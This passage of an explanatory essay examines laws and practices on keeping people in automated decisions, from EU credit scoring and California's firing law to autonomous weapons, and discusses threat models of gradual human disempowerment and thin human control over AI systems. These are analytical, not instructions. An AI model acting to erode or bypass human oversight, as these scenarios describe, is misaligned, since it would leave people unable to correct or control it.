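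The ruling depends on that factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court didn't set a refusal rate above which a score counts as a decision. If banks refused 97 of every 100 low scorers, the score would presumably count, but it's much less clear whether it would at 70. A lender can therefore reduce its legal risk by giving its officers real influence over the result. A less scrupulous lender could have them reverse a few refusals a month to make it look as if they had that influence.

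The court called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. But the exceptions are fairly generous. A lender that can show automation is necessary for the contract may decide by machine and provide a person only to customers who ask for one.

### A looser rule in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the default rule on automated decisions. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

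A refused borrower therefore keeps much the same rights as before, but the lender no longer needs a special reason to automate. Protection now depends more on borrowers using their rights. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 200 applicants in a year, 20 of them ask for a person to review the decision, and the reviewer corrects 15 of those refusals. The other 185 refusals stand. Many of those applicants probably didn't know they could ask for a review or assumed the computer was right.

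The European Commission has proposed a change in the same direction. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the proposal, the change would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft by the member states' governments appeared to drop the change.

### Firing people in California

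In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

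The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. This burden of proof helps workers, who usually can't see how their employer's software works.

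The reviewer's duty is weaker than it looks, because the law lets a reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a worker because her hand scanner recorded long idle periods. A manager who checks the recommendation against the scanner's log will find that the two agree, even if the scanner was broken. A conversation with her supervisor might reveal the fault, but the statute makes such evidence optional.

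Employers will also argue about when the duty applies. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". A company could say a score was one of six things it considered, and European banks might make a similar argument about credit scores.

The law is narrower than the one its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, first wanted. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025 because he thought it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors (The National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). The new law covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees, so the duty to corroborate doesn't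 apply when a program rejects a job applicant.

California has also barred hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, but Utah lets Doctronic's software renew some prescriptions on its own. An American patient's right to a human decision therefore depends partly on which state they live in.

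### Weapons and nuclear launch

The best-known American rule on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, although people often think it does. Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews if the military need is urgent.

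In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a clearer principle for nuclear weapons, that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement isn't a treaty, provides no way to check compliance, and doesn't settle how much software may shape what a leader believes. A president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's warning of incoming missiles decides whether to launch, but may be no better able to check the computer's output than the loan officer with 14 seconds per application. The agreement was probably easier to reach because neither country gains much by handing the launch decision to a machine, and a mistake could destroy both.

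Conventional weapons are harder to agree on. In a dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough for them. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier couldn't dictate how the military used its products.

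On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic went to court, and a judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

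Amodei's objection was that the systems still depend on human judgement for their validity, so it would no longer apply if they became reliable enough. The episode suggests that a single supplier can't impose a limit on a customer who can buy elsewhere, although OpenAI maintained that its own contract required human responsibility for the use of force. A military can satisfy that requirement by naming a responsible officer, without having anyone approve each target.

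An international treaty would bind both suppliers and customers, but none exists. In November 2026, countries met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.

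*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, reports that delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising to make it binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026. Activists told the agency that armed drones able to strike on their own had already been used in a few conflicts, but not widely.

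Ukraine was among the countries that supported or could accept a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though it is at war and has strong reasons to want autonomous drones itself. A country can consistently build a weapon because its enemy is building it and still prefer that both be banned from doing so, but it would be worse off if it alone kept to the limit.

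### What a reviewer costs

Companies face a milder version of this problem. The argument that competition will push people out of decisions runs as follows:

1. Human review adds cost and delay.
2. An organisation that drops it can charge less or answer sooner. Its rivals lose customers unless they drop it too.
3. Organisations stop training reviewers and plan their staffing, prices and deadlines around decisions that take seconds.
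4. Bringing people back would then require skills that few still have and more time than the new deadlines allow.

Managers who worry about losing business can end up removing people from decisions, even if none of them thinks this is good for society.

The pressure to remove people depends heavily on how much their work adds to costs. The insurer in the earlier example needed 167 hours a day to check 10,000 claims. At $30 an hour, that comes to about 50 cents a claim, which hardly matters if the average claim is $3,000. A taxi driver who costs $25 an hour and completes two trips in that time adds $12.50 to each trip, so a company with drivers will struggle to match the fares of one without them. In war, price may not matter at all. If jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, the operator can't approve the strike, so the army must either let the drone decide alone or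 give up the strike.

The argument also depends on review being worth keeping. The insurer's reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected, so its customers would be better off if competition forced it to drop that kind of review. The danger of losing review to competition is greater where review works but its benefits go to someone other than the company that pays for it, such as a bank applicant who would otherwise be wrongly refused and never find out.

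A law can relieve this pressure by imposing the same cost on every competitor. A California warehouse that reviews dismissals won't lose business to the one next door for doing so if both obey the law. But the penalty has to exceed what an employer saves by breaking the law. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $200 in staff time, and an employer that skips it has a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is only $50. Public prosecutors can also sue for punitive damages and legal fees, which makes the real risk higher. A state's law works better for warehouses, which have to be near their customers, than for online services that can move elsewhere.

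### From company decisions to loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the competition argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run. Employers have to attract workers, and governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI systems came to do most of this work more cheaply, institutions would lose one of their main reasons to do what people want.

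A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on workers' pay has a financial reason to keep them healthy and educated, and a general strike would hurt it badly. If nearly all its revenue came from companies run by AI systems, a strike would cost it little. Some states that depend on oil revenue already have a similar relationship with their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of human influence in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying, and AI-written media could make the new arrangements seem normal.

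They think this could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its owner, and that it could become irreversible and even threaten human survival. It is a version of the "passive" loss of control described in the first section, except that competition pushes people to hand over decisions even if they don't trust the machines very much.

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook expects a tipping point at which AI is so much better than people that relying on human decisions, creativity, care or leadership no longer makes sense. People would then gradually lose skills they now take for granted, including critical thinking. Krook thinks humans becoming more like machines is a greater threat than machines becoming like humans, which is what others worry about.

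If Krook is right, even a good law on human oversight could fail, because the person it keeps in the decision might no longer know how to judge the case. The best evidence of such skill loss in the earlier sections was the fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors, but that study covered only one skill over a short period. Chess is a counterexample, since computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but people still play and use computers to train. However, people play chess for its own sake, which gives them a reason to keep practising that insurance claim reviewers lack.

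Kulveit and colleagues' argument has a weakness too, because political influence can outlast economic usefulness, at least for one group. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Supporters of the theory could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on everybody else's work, and that nobody has seen an election system survive when almost no one's work is needed. That reply is reasonable, but it also means the theory's most important step has no direct evidence.

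### Why adoption may stay slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much less dramatic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A model can improve every few months while hospitals take many years to change their procedures.

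"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health-software company Epic sold to American hospitals. The program did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was data leakage because a doctor who prescribes them may already suspect an infection. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators more cautious about the next product.

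Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people's work to shift towards controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from manual work to running machines. Control in their sense includes specifying the task, limiting what a system may access, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs. It doesn't require a person to check each decision. They also argue that businesses have a commercial reason to keep control, because a system that makes too many mistakes isn't worth using.

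Driverless taxis lend some support to that last point, since an unsafe company lost out to a more cautious one. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, lost its California permit to carry passengers without a driver after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service the following year, while Waymo expanded. But a crash in a city street is visible, and a regulator had the power to withdraw Cruise's permit. When a lender's model wrongly refuses good borrowers, the mistakes may be hard to see, and there may be no regulator with similar power over the lender.

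### What organisations have handed over

The evidence from 2026 fits each theory in different fields. In programming, people quickly stopped approving each decision. Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, which also spared users constant interruptions. This looks like the early stage of what the competition argument predicts, although Anthropic's own test suggested that the people were not contributing much. Programmers can also usually undo a bad change, while surgeons often can't.

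Medicine has moved far more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Eight years after LumineticsCore's authorisation, autonomous diagnosis is still unusual, and the Swedish breast-screening trial still had a radiologist read every X-ray. Utah's prescription scheme goes further, but within narrow limits.

Personnel management falls somewhere between the two. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* cites a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which 90% of American managers said their company had at least one tool for managing workers by algorithm, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. These figures include tools that only plan shifts as well as those that recommend dismissals, and they don't measure how many tools decide alone. But Japanese companies could buy much the same software as American ones, so the gap suggests that adoption depends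 on laws, customs and labour markets as well as on the technology.

Work has also shifted towards control, but there are very few controllers, even at companies that can truthfully say people supervise their systems. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for about 3,000 cars. Ordinary taxis would have needed 3,000 drivers, so Waymo had about 98% fewer people on duty, not counting those who clean and repair the cars. At Anthropic, about 50 transcripts a week reached a person, out of more than a billion agent decisions a month.

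Narayanan and Kapoor could count these examples as evidence for their view, and so could Kulveit and colleagues. They disagree about whether a few controllers keep enough power. Seventy people can keep a fleet of taxis safe if the cars seldom need help, the staff can see what is wrong, and somebody can stop the service, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut. They would have much less control if stopping the cars left a city without transport. That kind of dependence would make the handover hard to reverse, but few high-stakes services have reached it so far.

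### Agreeing to slow down

The companies that build AI models feel the pressure most directly, since one that spends an extra six months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a collective answer in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that his company would admit evaluators too.

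Admitting evaluators is the easiest of the three proposals, because a company can do it alone and loses little if its competitors don't follow. The evaluators could find weaknesses that the company missed or preferred not to mention, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. But they can't remove the company's reason to hurry. Coordinating the pace would address that reason, but rivals who agree to delay their products may break competition law unless a government permits it. Each would also need a way to know whether the others were keeping the agreement.

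Governments have so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though a company that broke it would risk its reputation. Companies that comply could still lose business to developers that didn't sign.
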